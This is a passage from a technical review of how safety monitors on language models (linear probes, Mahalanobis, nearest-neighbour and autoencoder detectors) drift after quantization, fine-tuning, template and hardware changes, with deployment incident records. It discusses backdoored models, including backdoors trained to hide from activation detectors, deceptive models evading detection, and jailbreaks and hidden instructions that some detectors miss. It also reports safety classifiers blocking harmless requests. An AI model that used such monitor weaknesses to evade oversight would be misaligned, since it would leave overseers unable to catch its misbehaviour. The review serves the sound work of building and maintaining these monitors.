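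The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group, but in only two of the nine in the second. Shire and Kim point out that they can't conclude from this that updates to chat models are safer for a probe than turning a base model into a chat model, because the two groups also differ in how the model received the prompt.

### A shift and a stretch

Shire and Kim also tested the assumption that one shift and one stretch describe how an update changes the scores. They took the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the harmless scores before the update, and the corresponding μ₁ and σ₁ after it. They then moved each old score *x* to

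μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Suppose the mean rises from −4 to −3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. An old score of −2 was 2 standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes −3 + 2 × 1.2 = −0.6. The model's predicted false-positive rate is the share of moved scores at or above the old threshold. Shire and Kim compared this rate with the real one and counted the model as right if its ratio of new to old rates was within a factor of 1.5 of the real ratio. If the real rate tripled, any prediction between 2 and 4.5 times the old rate would count as right.

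For the second group of updates, they wrote down their predictions before they had any scores to evaluate. They tested each of the nine updates at seven layers:

| Cases | Total | Right with shift and stretch | Right with shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group, all | 63 | 57 (90.5%) | 46 (73.0%) |
| Second group, rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 | 22 | 17 (77%) | 9 (41%) |
| First group, rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 | 120 | 103 (86%) | 32 (27%) |

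The 90.5% figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of those cases barely moved and any sensible model would get them right. The 22 cases that did move are a harder test, and the typical error on them was about 20%. The stretch matters, since an operator who corrected only for the change in the mean would be wrong about most of the updates that cause trouble.

The model uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but not forecast it. It is also less reliable when alarms become rarer. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who shifts every score by the same amount, and the model was right in only 66% of cases. All the misses came when the attacker lowered the scores. Few harmless prompts then remain above the threshold, so a small error in the tail makes a large relative difference.

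### Agreement with other work

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar results. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on answers from its larger R1 model. All the models in a family split the prompts into the same tokens, and Tsatsos used no template.

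AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so Tsatsos judges that the probes can be reused. But false alarms rose, as in Shire and Kim's work. The probes flag a prompt when they estimate at least a 50% chance that it is unsafe. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, they flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek models. The threshold wasn't chosen to meet a target false-alarm rate, so we can't compare these figures directly with a 1% target.

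Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned inside each new model. It had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but larger angles were not associated with larger losses in AUROC. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the scores followed simple bell curves, a probe on the DeepSeek models would keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the two classes. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe ignores.

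A threshold can also become unreliable when the traffic changes, even if the model stays the same. On the base models, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set.

Shire and Kim also describe *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous paper under review that follows probes with a 5% false-positive target through the training stages of two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Again, the ranking of prompts held but the threshold drifted. The threshold moved less when the model being updated was already a chat model than when it was a base model, which makes it more plausible that the two groups in Shire and Kim's study differ for the same reason.

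### Fine-tuning compared with serving changes

The experiments on fine-tuning give a sense of scale, because they change the weights through training but keep the tokenizer and the template. Duan used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained correction to a model's weights. The corrections came from three kinds of training data: general instructions, refusals of harmful requests, and rewriting text to remove personal data. Duan also tested QLoRA, which trains the correction on top of a model quantized to 4 bits. The frozen probes did far worse than after quantization alone:

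| Update | Probe tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 by method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The second and third rows of fine-tuning results include a comparison of two ways to serve a LoRA correction. An operator can keep the correction separate and apply it while the model runs, or add it to the weights beforehand. Both methods do the same calculation in different ways. One method showed a large drop and the other did not in only three of 720 matched pairs of tests. The damage therefore comes from the training, and the serving method hardly matters.

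Duan describes QLoRA as the most damaging update, but all the QLoRA tests used refusal training, while the LoRA figures average over the three kinds of data. When Bakker and Louizos used both methods to train on the same refusal data, neither was consistently more damaging. On the smaller of their two models, standard probes lost 8.0 to 9.7 points of AUROC with LoRA and 9.3 to 9.8 with QLoRA. On the larger model, they lost 5.1 to 8.1 points with LoRA and 4.8 to 5.8 with QLoRA.

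Some probes were much more fragile than others. The probes for personal data had large drops in 360 of 630 tests. Quantization can account for at most 16 of these, so more than four in five of the fine-tuning tests on these probes showed a large drop. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning had trained the model to handle personal data differently. At the other extreme, the probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes had large drops in only 8% of all their tests.

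A fine-tuned model usually still separates the two classes, but along a different direction from the one the old probe uses. In 42 tests, Duan trained a new probe on the fine-tuned model, and it typically recovered 98% of the AUROC that the old probe had lost.

Shire and Kim found much smaller AUROC losses in their own LoRA experiments, with a median of about 0.009, and they can't explain the difference. It may be partly due to the position the probes read, since Duan's probes read the last position and Shire and Kim's average over the prompt. In the OLMo-2 update where a template replaced raw text, Shire and Kim's averaging probe gained 0.003 of AUROC, while their last-position probe lost 0.048.

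The same experiments suggest why chat training raises false alarms. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. After only 25 steps of safety training, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after general training. More steps didn't raise the rate further. Safety training also moved the activations of harmless prompts slightly towards the probe's harmful side. Shire and Kim offer this explanation as an interpretation, based on one training run for each dataset. If it is right, training a model to be cautious also makes an old probe flag more harmless prompts.

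### Why blame is hard to assign

Companies release a new model as a package of weights, settings, tokenizer and template. If the alarm rate changes after an operator installs the package, the operator can't tell from the before-and-after figures which part caused the change.

The false-positive rate rose from about 1% to about 2.3% in the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1. Shire and Kim measured the old weights with the old template and the new weights with the new template. Separating the effects of the weights and the template would also require measuring the two mixed combinations. If the old weights gave 2.3% with the new template, and the new weights gave 1% with the old one, the template would be the cause. The opposite result would point to the weights. If both mixed combinations gave 1%, the rise would occur only when the new weights and new template were used together,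 and it could not sensibly be divided between them.

Some mixtures make little sense. The OLMo-2 base model never learned to read a chat template, so we would learn little about the template's effect on the trained model from the base model's activations on templated text. Pairing the old weights with a new tokenizer is worse, because they have no learned embeddings for the new entries. New versions may also use a different number format or need newer serving software with different kernels. The experiments on those changes suggest that they matter less than new weights, but they are still possible causes. If the monitor reads answers, the new model's behaviour is another possible cause, as it was after quantization.

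The remedy depends on the cause. The operator may be able to restore the old default system text if the new text causes the false alarms, but needs a new threshold or probe if the new weights cause them. An operator who can try the new template on the old model before switching the weights gets one of the missing measurements with little effort.

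## Evidence on anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors should be more sensitive than probes to many harmless serving changes, because a shift in almost any direction can make an activation look unusual, while a probe responds only to shifts along its own direction. Researchers have mostly tested how well these detectors catch attacks, rather than how they respond to a new serving stack.

### How detectors measure distance from normal

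The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average normal activation, relative to how much normal activations vary in each direction. If the directions vary independently, the squared distance is

*D*² = (*x*₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (*x*₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + …

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of normal activations in each direction. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An activation 10 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 1, while one only 5 units away in the second has a distance of 5.

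A variant described in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) first rescales every activation to length one. A serving change that shrank all activations by the same proportion would then not change the score.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an activation to the few closest stored activations. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data, as *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) points out. A related method, the local outlier factor, checks whether an activation lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

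Other detectors use the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that encodes an activation and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on normal activations, so it should rebuild activations like those well and others badly. A large error therefore suggests an anomaly. Rounding noise can add to the error if the autoencoder never learned to reproduce it.

### How small changes add up

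In an idealised model, activations vary independently along 4,096 directions, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A serving change adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each direction, which raises the variance to 1.01.

For a probe whose weight vector has length one, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to about 1.005, so a threshold of 2.326 flags about 1.03% of harmless requests instead of 1%.

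A squared-distance detector adds up 4,096 squares. Each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the total has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.5. With a bell curve as an approximation, the 1% threshold is

4,096 + 2.326 × 90.5 ≈ 4,306.5

The noise raises the mean to 4,137 and the standard deviation to 91.4. The threshold is now only 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the detector flags about 3.2% of harmless requests. (The exact distribution gives about 3.1%.)

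The two monitors differ because noise is as likely to lower a probe's score as to raise it, but it makes every square larger on average. The table gives the false-positive rate for different amounts of noise:

| Noise, as a share of normal variation | Probe | Squared-distance detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 1.01% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.03% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 1.13% | 31% |

A systematic shift has a similar effect. If every activation moves by 0.1 in each dimension, the detector again flags about 3.2%, while a typical probe would flag about 1.2% or 0.8%, depending on the sign. But the detector isn't always more affected than a probe. If a probe pointed exactly along the shift, its scores would move by 6.4 standard deviations, and it could flag nearly everything.

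These calculations assume that the operator set the detector's threshold using noise-free activations. If the old configuration was just as noisy as the new one, for example because only the batch size changed, the average distance stays the same.

Real noise may also be smaller or less even. Khatri found that changing the batch size in bf16 moved prompt activations by roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. The effect would be negligible if the noise were equally small relative to the activations' normal variation. But the relative noise could be higher, because real activations may share a large component that adds to their length and not to their variation.

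Khatri also ranked the 50 directions in which activations vary most, once by normal variation and once by noise, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88. If noise were exactly proportional to normal variation, every direction would have the same relative noise, as in the calculation. But the rankings can be similar without noise being proportional, and they don't cover the thousands of directions with less variation.

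Noise in those quieter directions could greatly increase false positives. If noise is twice the size of normal variation in just 41 of the 4,096 directions and absent from the rest, the detector's false-positive rate rises to about 32%, while the rate for a probe that uses all directions equally rises to only about 1.1%.

Detectors can't safely ignore directions with little normal variation, because attacks may show up there. For that reason, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) give these directions more weight in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. This weighting would also magnify any serving noise in them.

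### When neighbours change

Khatri also measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours an activation keeps when the configuration changes. The overlap is the number of neighbours common to both runs, divided by the number that appear in either. At the last prompt token, the overlap was about 0.95 in bf16 and 0.99 in fp16. Replacing one neighbour out of ten gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so the overlap would be 0.95 if about a quarter of the activations swapped one neighbour and the rest swapped none.

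By generated token 20, the overlap in bf16 had fallen to about 0.45 when only the batch size changed. Most of this fall seems to come from changed text. About a quarter of the texts had a different token at that position. If activations from changed text lose all their old neighbours, their overlap is zero. Activations from unchanged text still lose about a quarter of their neighbours, because the text of those neighbours has changed, so their overlap is 7.5/12.5, or 0.6. The average is then 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which matches the measured figure. In fp16, where only 3.6% of texts differed, the same calculation gives about 0.90, and Khatri measured 0.89 for Llama and 0.86 for Qwen.

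Khatri recomputed the whole collection of activations in each configuration, but an operator would normally keep the stored activations fixed. A request whose text didn't change would then keep most of its neighbours, which suggests that a deployed detector would be more stable than 0.45 implies.

Swapping neighbours also doesn't necessarily change the alarm. If the tenth neighbour was at a distance of 5.00 and its replacement is at 5.01, the score barely moves. An operator can gain a little stability by using more neighbours, since overlap at the prompt was 94.2% for five neighbours and 95.9% for fifty. Khatri did not measure how often a nearest-neighbour monitor raises a false alarm.

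### Ordinary answers by unusual routes

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced its output through an unusual internal process, which is more specific than checking for an unusual activation. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that described it in 2022.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay there. It could also predict the same picture because it expects a thief to tamper with the cameras. ARC hoped that a detector could use such a difference in the reasons for a prediction to catch a model that behaved honestly in training and began to deceive people after deployment.

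In this approach, an input is an anomaly if the model processes it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is odd. An ideal detector of this kind should therefore ignore rounding noise that leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. But ARC had no adequate formal definition of a "reason" at the time, and most tests on language models have used the distance measures above, which don't distinguish changes in reasoning from other changes.

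### Tests with quirky models

The research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models that answer as well as they can when a question mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The anomaly detector sees only Alice's questions in training and then has to flag Bob's. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the detector did this well, with an AUROC of 0.95.

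A detector could succeed at this task just by noticing the name, however. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made it harder by using 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of Alice's names, then tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. The table shows the average AUROC across datasets:

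| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on estimated effects of model parts | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy, which also uses unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The third detector comes closest to ARC's idea. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, it estimates how much the answer would change if the head produced its average output instead. It did no better overall than detectors that use activations directly.

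The averages combine tasks with very different results. On Llama, average AUROC was at least 0.89 for each arithmetic dataset but between 0.42 and 0.53 for the others (0.5 is chance). The model had not properly learned to treat the names differently on three of those other datasets, but detection was close to chance even on the remaining two, where it had.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes the results as discouraging and says the group gave this work a lower priority. A model could evidently behave differently without its activations changing enough for these detectors to detect the change.

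### Backdoors and jailbreaks

Later researchers have reported higher detection rates, mostly on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) slightly alter a model's weights about 1,000 times. Each time, they measure the model's loss, or how poorly it now predicts its own original answer. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so the detector flags an input whose losses don't follow those of trusted inputs.

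They compared this method with simpler detectors on Gemma 2-2B, a small model fine-tuned to answer with a hostile phrase when triggered. These are the AUROC values:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| A user who is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| A fixed marker, with training to hide it in the activations | 0.660 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

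The new method is far better at detecting the two harder backdoors, but it takes about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for the others. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and passing only suspicious inputs to theirs. That arrangement would miss any attack that the fast detector did not flag, and if a serving change made the fast detector flag three times as many inputs, the slow one would have to run on three times as many.

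Min and colleagues designed a much faster detector. It measures how the activation at the last prompt token changes from each layer to the next, computes a Mahalanobis-type distance for each change, and combines the distances. It needs only 200 clean examples and adds less than 0.1% to the running time. Across four models, it caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that asked the model to play an unrestricted character, and all the text instructions that attackers had hidden in emails or coding questions.

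When the hidden instruction was a piece of code, the detector caught every case in emails but only 43% in coding questions on Llama-3-8B. Code looks out of place in an email, but not among other code. A detector of this kind responds to what is unusual in its setting, which isn't always what is harmful.

### False alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs

Min and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs, but in the backdoor tests it flagged an average of 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. Chance alone could explain a deviation of a few points for one model, since 10% of 200 examples is only 20. Because the rates for all four models were above 10%, the clean test inputs may have differed somewhat from the calibration examples, or the calibration method may set the threshold slightly too low.

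Either way, these rates are far above what a large company would accept from a monitor that blocks answers. A rate of 12.5% means 125,000 flags per million harmless requests, whereas Anthropic's classifier system flags about 500 per million exchanges in production.

EleutherAI's tests included a harmless shift, because Alice's test questions were harder than the training questions and used new names. *MAD research update* reports that on questions about city populations, this shift visibly separated the harmless test activations from the training activations. A threshold set on the training examples could have flagged many of the harder questions. But EleutherAI measured AUROC within the test set, where both Alice's and Bob's questions had shifted, so the results don't show how many false alarms such a threshold would have raised.

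The harmless shift was sometimes extreme. In one science dataset, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The detectors' AUROC averaged 0.52 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. The detectors may have responded more to the change in correct answers than to the change in behaviour.

None of these studies appears to have changed the batch size, number format, chip or quantization between training a detector and testing it. The closest evidence comes from two other kinds of mismatch between training and testing.

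In the first, Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI trained a normalising flow on the original Llama model and used it on the fine-tuned quirky ones. A normalising flow is a network that turns activations into numbers with a simple, known distribution. When they scored inputs by the flow's original definition of normal, average AUROC was only 0.581. It rose to 0.737 when they kept the flow but remeasured the mean and variation of its output on trusted examples from the quirky model. They couldn't tell whether fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had caused the mismatch, and fine-tuning is a bigger change than most serving changes. Still, the result shows that an old definition of normal can fail while the activations remain informative.

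In the second, Keenan and colleagues tested an image classifier and added random noise to their trusted images. With the most noise, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.717 for one way of combining the correlations but stayed at about 0.98 for a simple average. Noise in pixels is different from rounding noise inside a language model, but the result suggests that two versions of a detector can respond very differently to the same disturbance.

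### Why operators might still want one

The main advantage of an anomaly detector is that it needs no examples of the behaviour it should catch. A probe may fail on a new kind of jailbreak, and a company may have no genuine examples of its own model deceiving people. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested how much accuracy an operator gives up by training on safe data alone. Here are their AUROC results for three of the six models:

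| Monitor | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on safe and unsafe examples | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Distance between selected features | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.856 |
| Reconstruction error with selected features | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.901 |

The probe is clearly better when labelled examples of the right kind are available, but the detectors do fairly well without any. Chen and colleagues also warn that harmless inputs unlike the safe training data can cause false positives.

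Chen and colleagues' own designs group the safe examples into clusters and compare a new input with its nearest cluster, using only 1% to 2% of a sparse autoencoder's features. Using fewer numbers could also reduce the build-up of noise. In the idealised calculation, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 1.4% for a detector that used 200 directions, compared with 3.2% for one that used 4,096. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and Duan's quantization experiments suggest that individual features can be fragile.

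A detector trained only on safe data is also easy to refit after a serving change, because the operator can run stored benign prompts through the new configuration and measure normal activations again. But the operator should check the model's answers to those prompts first. If the change has made the model misbehave on some of them, the refitted detector would classify that behaviour as normal.

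## Records from deployed systems

AI companies' reports on serving faults focus on the quality of the answers and contain little about monitors. They still show which kinds of change reach users, how long those changes go unnoticed, and what a monitor would probably have measured in the meantime. Anthropic has published two detailed reports, but that doesn't mean its systems fail more often than other companies' systems.

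### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults, which overlapped in time:

| Fault | What changed | Models and dates | Repair |
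|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some requests went to servers configured for a longer context window | Sonnet 4, from August 5 | New routing logic on September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 |
| Stray characters | A misconfigured speed optimization on TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Dropped tokens | New token-selection code triggered a compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests, from August 25 | Rollback on September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3) |

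The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. The routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server would probably get the same server for the next message. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, or Google, where it peaked at less than 0.0004%.

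Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers. Developers often lengthen a model's context by changing how it encodes token positions. If Anthropic did that, even a probe that reads only the prompt would have received different activations on every misrouted request.

Staff might not have noticed the misrouting in the alarm log at first, though. Suppose a monitor normally flags 500 exchanges in a million, as Anthropic's later classifier system did in its shadow deployment, and flags misrouted exchanges twice as often. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the count rises from 500 to 504, while chance alone moves it by about 22 either way. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 580, which staff could notice. They would then look for a change made in the last few days and find the load-balancing change, although the fault was more than three weeks old.

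The misconfigured TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. After the rollback, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### How the most likely token disappeared

The compiler fault is the most relevant of the three to numerical changes because it began with a mismatch between number formats. Claude computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processors work natively in fp32, and the compiler converted some operations to fp32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could identify different ones.

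As a simplified example, suppose the sampler keeps only tokens at least as probable as the most probable one. If one operation stores that token's probability as 0.6300 in fp32, and another reads it in bf16 as 0.6289, the token falls below the 0.6300 threshold and the sampler discards it.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a token at temperature zero. In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in approximate top-k, a routine that quickly finds the most probable tokens when a model is spread over tens of chips. The routine is expected to make errors only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most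 likely token.

The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too, as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate routine with an exact one and moved more of the sampling calculations to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

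The repair was itself a serving change. Anthropic warned that the exact routine might treat tokens near the top-p cutoff slightly differently, and that users might want to adjust their top-p settings again. An operator who had adjusted a monitor during the fault would have needed to check it again after the repair.

### Why users noticed first

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's running record of the incident, says detailed user reports helped find the faults, which Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had not caught. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token mid-answer may not change the final result that a benchmark scores. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

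Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the faulty answers (Willison, 2025).

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, some of which now run continuously on the production systems. A test on a separate, correctly configured server can't detect that users' requests are going to other servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of unit tests (small automatic checks of single components) and thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations. A unit test that compared the approximate routine with an exact one could have caught the dropped tokens, but only if it happened to use a batch size and surrounding operations that triggered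 the bug.

### What an alarm would have meant

All three faults made answers worse, so an increase in a monitor's alarms in those weeks would have reflected a real change. Staff would have mistaken the cause if they had taken the alarms as evidence of jailbreaks or deception.

The fault determines which monitors would have reacted. A sampler fault such as dropped tokens could not affect a probe reading a user's first message, but in a longer conversation the probe would also read Claude's earlier, faulty answers. Monitors that read generated text had more to react to. A few Thai characters in an English answer are unusual, and attackers sometimes ask models to answer in code to get past a classifier, so an output monitor could plausibly have flagged the characters as such an attempt.

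Staff who read some of the flagged answers would probably have noticed that the text was garbled. If they had instead assumed that the extra alarms were harmless drift and raised the threshold to stop them, they would have silenced a correct warning about a broken server.

We don't know whether the faults also made Claude less safe. Anthropic did not report whether Claude complied with more harmful requests during those weeks. Its safety evaluations did not detect the degradation. This could be because Claude still refused harmful requests as often as before, or because the tests weren't sensitive enough.

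### Changes around the model in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another series of complaints to three changes in the software that surrounds the model in Claude Code and two related products. This time the API and the systems that run the model had worked normally.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on April 7 after users said they preferred better answers. On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

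The remaining change had a bug. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them faster and cheaper for users to resume. The software should have done this once per session, but it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

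For a monitor, the added instruction and the missing reasoning resemble a change of prompt template. A deception probe could also have flagged the forgetfulness as lying. The FIBS dataset for deception probes labels a statement as a lie when it contradicts a fact given earlier in the conversation, and an agent that has lost its reasoning may contradict itself without intending to deceive. Nobody has published probe scores from these sessions, so this is only a possibility.

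The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 review the faulty code, along with the other code it needed for context, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure each line's effect. The same procedure would work for a monitor if the company recorded probe scores along with the quality results.

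### Surges of false alarms

Two surges of false alarms in 2026 followed changes to the monitors themselves. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, a language model called Guardian reviews the coding agent's actions according to a written prompt. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reports that Guardian began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft after OpenAI released a new version of that prompt on July 9. OpenAI restored the old prompt on July 13. The release note that Vaughan quotes confirms that OpenAI rolled back "a prompting regression", but it gives no figures, so the size of the surge is unknown.

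This could have happened without any change to the coding model. A monitor that is itself a language model has its own prompt, and rewording that prompt can shift many verdicts in the same direction.

The other surge came after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with an updated classifier for violations of its usage policy. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users complained of many more blocked harmless requests. The updated classifier is the most likely cause, but the model changed at the same time, and complaints alone aren't enough to separate the two effects or measure how much the false-positive rate rose.

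A false alarm can also look like a serving fault to the user. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with several layers of safeguards. In February 2026, a subscriber noticed that the model had become slower and felt different, and found a log line showing that the older GPT-5.2 had answered instead. The subscriber posted the log as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Vaughan explains that OpenAI sends traffic to GPT-5.2 when its classifier judges the risk to be high, so an alarm could have caused the switch.

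Another user blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged some accounts for cyber abuse. If that is right, a software fault caused false alarms in a deployed system. But the posts don't establish the cause, and nothing in them suggests that a change in how the model ran was involved.

Short status notices provide even less evidence. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in unsafe-topic detection on October 27, in a product that screens traffic to customers' AI applications. The company said it was working on a fix, but the notice doesn't give the cause or specify whether the detector was missing unsafe prompts or flagging safe ones. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records that engineers had identified the cause of an 80-minute outage in September, but doesn't describe it.

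Even a fuller notice can leave out a lot. Anthropic's notice of September 9, 2025, described two resolved faults, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem eight days later described three faults and put the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected in the worst hour at 16%.

### The same model from different providers

Anyone with enough chips can serve an open-weight model, so customers can buy the same model from many companies. *Token Arena* (2026) notes that 20 or more providers commonly serve models such as Llama 3.3 70B, and that a provider often offers two or more versions, such as standard and faster. The versions may use bf16 or an 8-bit format, and providers don't always disclose which.

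*DiFR* (2025) reports a small audit of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers sent each provider 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and collected up to 500 tokens per answer. They then ran the answers through their own bf16 copy of the model and measured how far each token scored below the copy's top-scoring token. If the top token scores 12.0 and the provider's token scores 11.9, rounding could easily explain the gap. If the provider's token scores only 5, the provider is probably doing something different. Because the copy predicts each token from the provider's preceding text, one early difference doesn't make all the later tokens count as errors.

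The scores varied substantially between providers, with Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra among those further from the reference. Heavy quantization would raise the score, but so would a different tokenizer or chat template, which *DiFR* counts as a benign choice. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a provider served a worse model.

A difference that is harmless to users can still affect a monitor. In the experiments on prompt format, changing the wording damaged some probes more than 4-bit quantization damaged others. A threshold that works at one provider may therefore fail at another, even if both serve the same weights and give equally good answers.

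Customers normally receive text, not activations, so only the provider can run a probe. These differences can still affect a customer's own text monitor through the answers it reads. Some customers let software choose a provider for each request, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats this routing as one reason hosted models differ. The mix of serving stacks can then change from hour to hour without the customer deciding to change it, much as batch size does within one company.

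### How companies recheck their monitors

Anthropic doesn't explain in either of its postmortems how it rechecks its activation monitors after an infrastructure change. It requires the versions of Claude on its three kinds of chip to meet strict equivalence standards, but it doesn't say whether those standards cover probe scores as well as answers. It trained the new probe for Claude Opus 4.8 after a change of model, not of chip or kernel.

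None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of a harmless serving change setting off a safety monitor. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against large, lasting surges of false alarms from monitors that block answers, because users complain loudly about such surges. OpenAI withdrew the Guardian prompt within four days.

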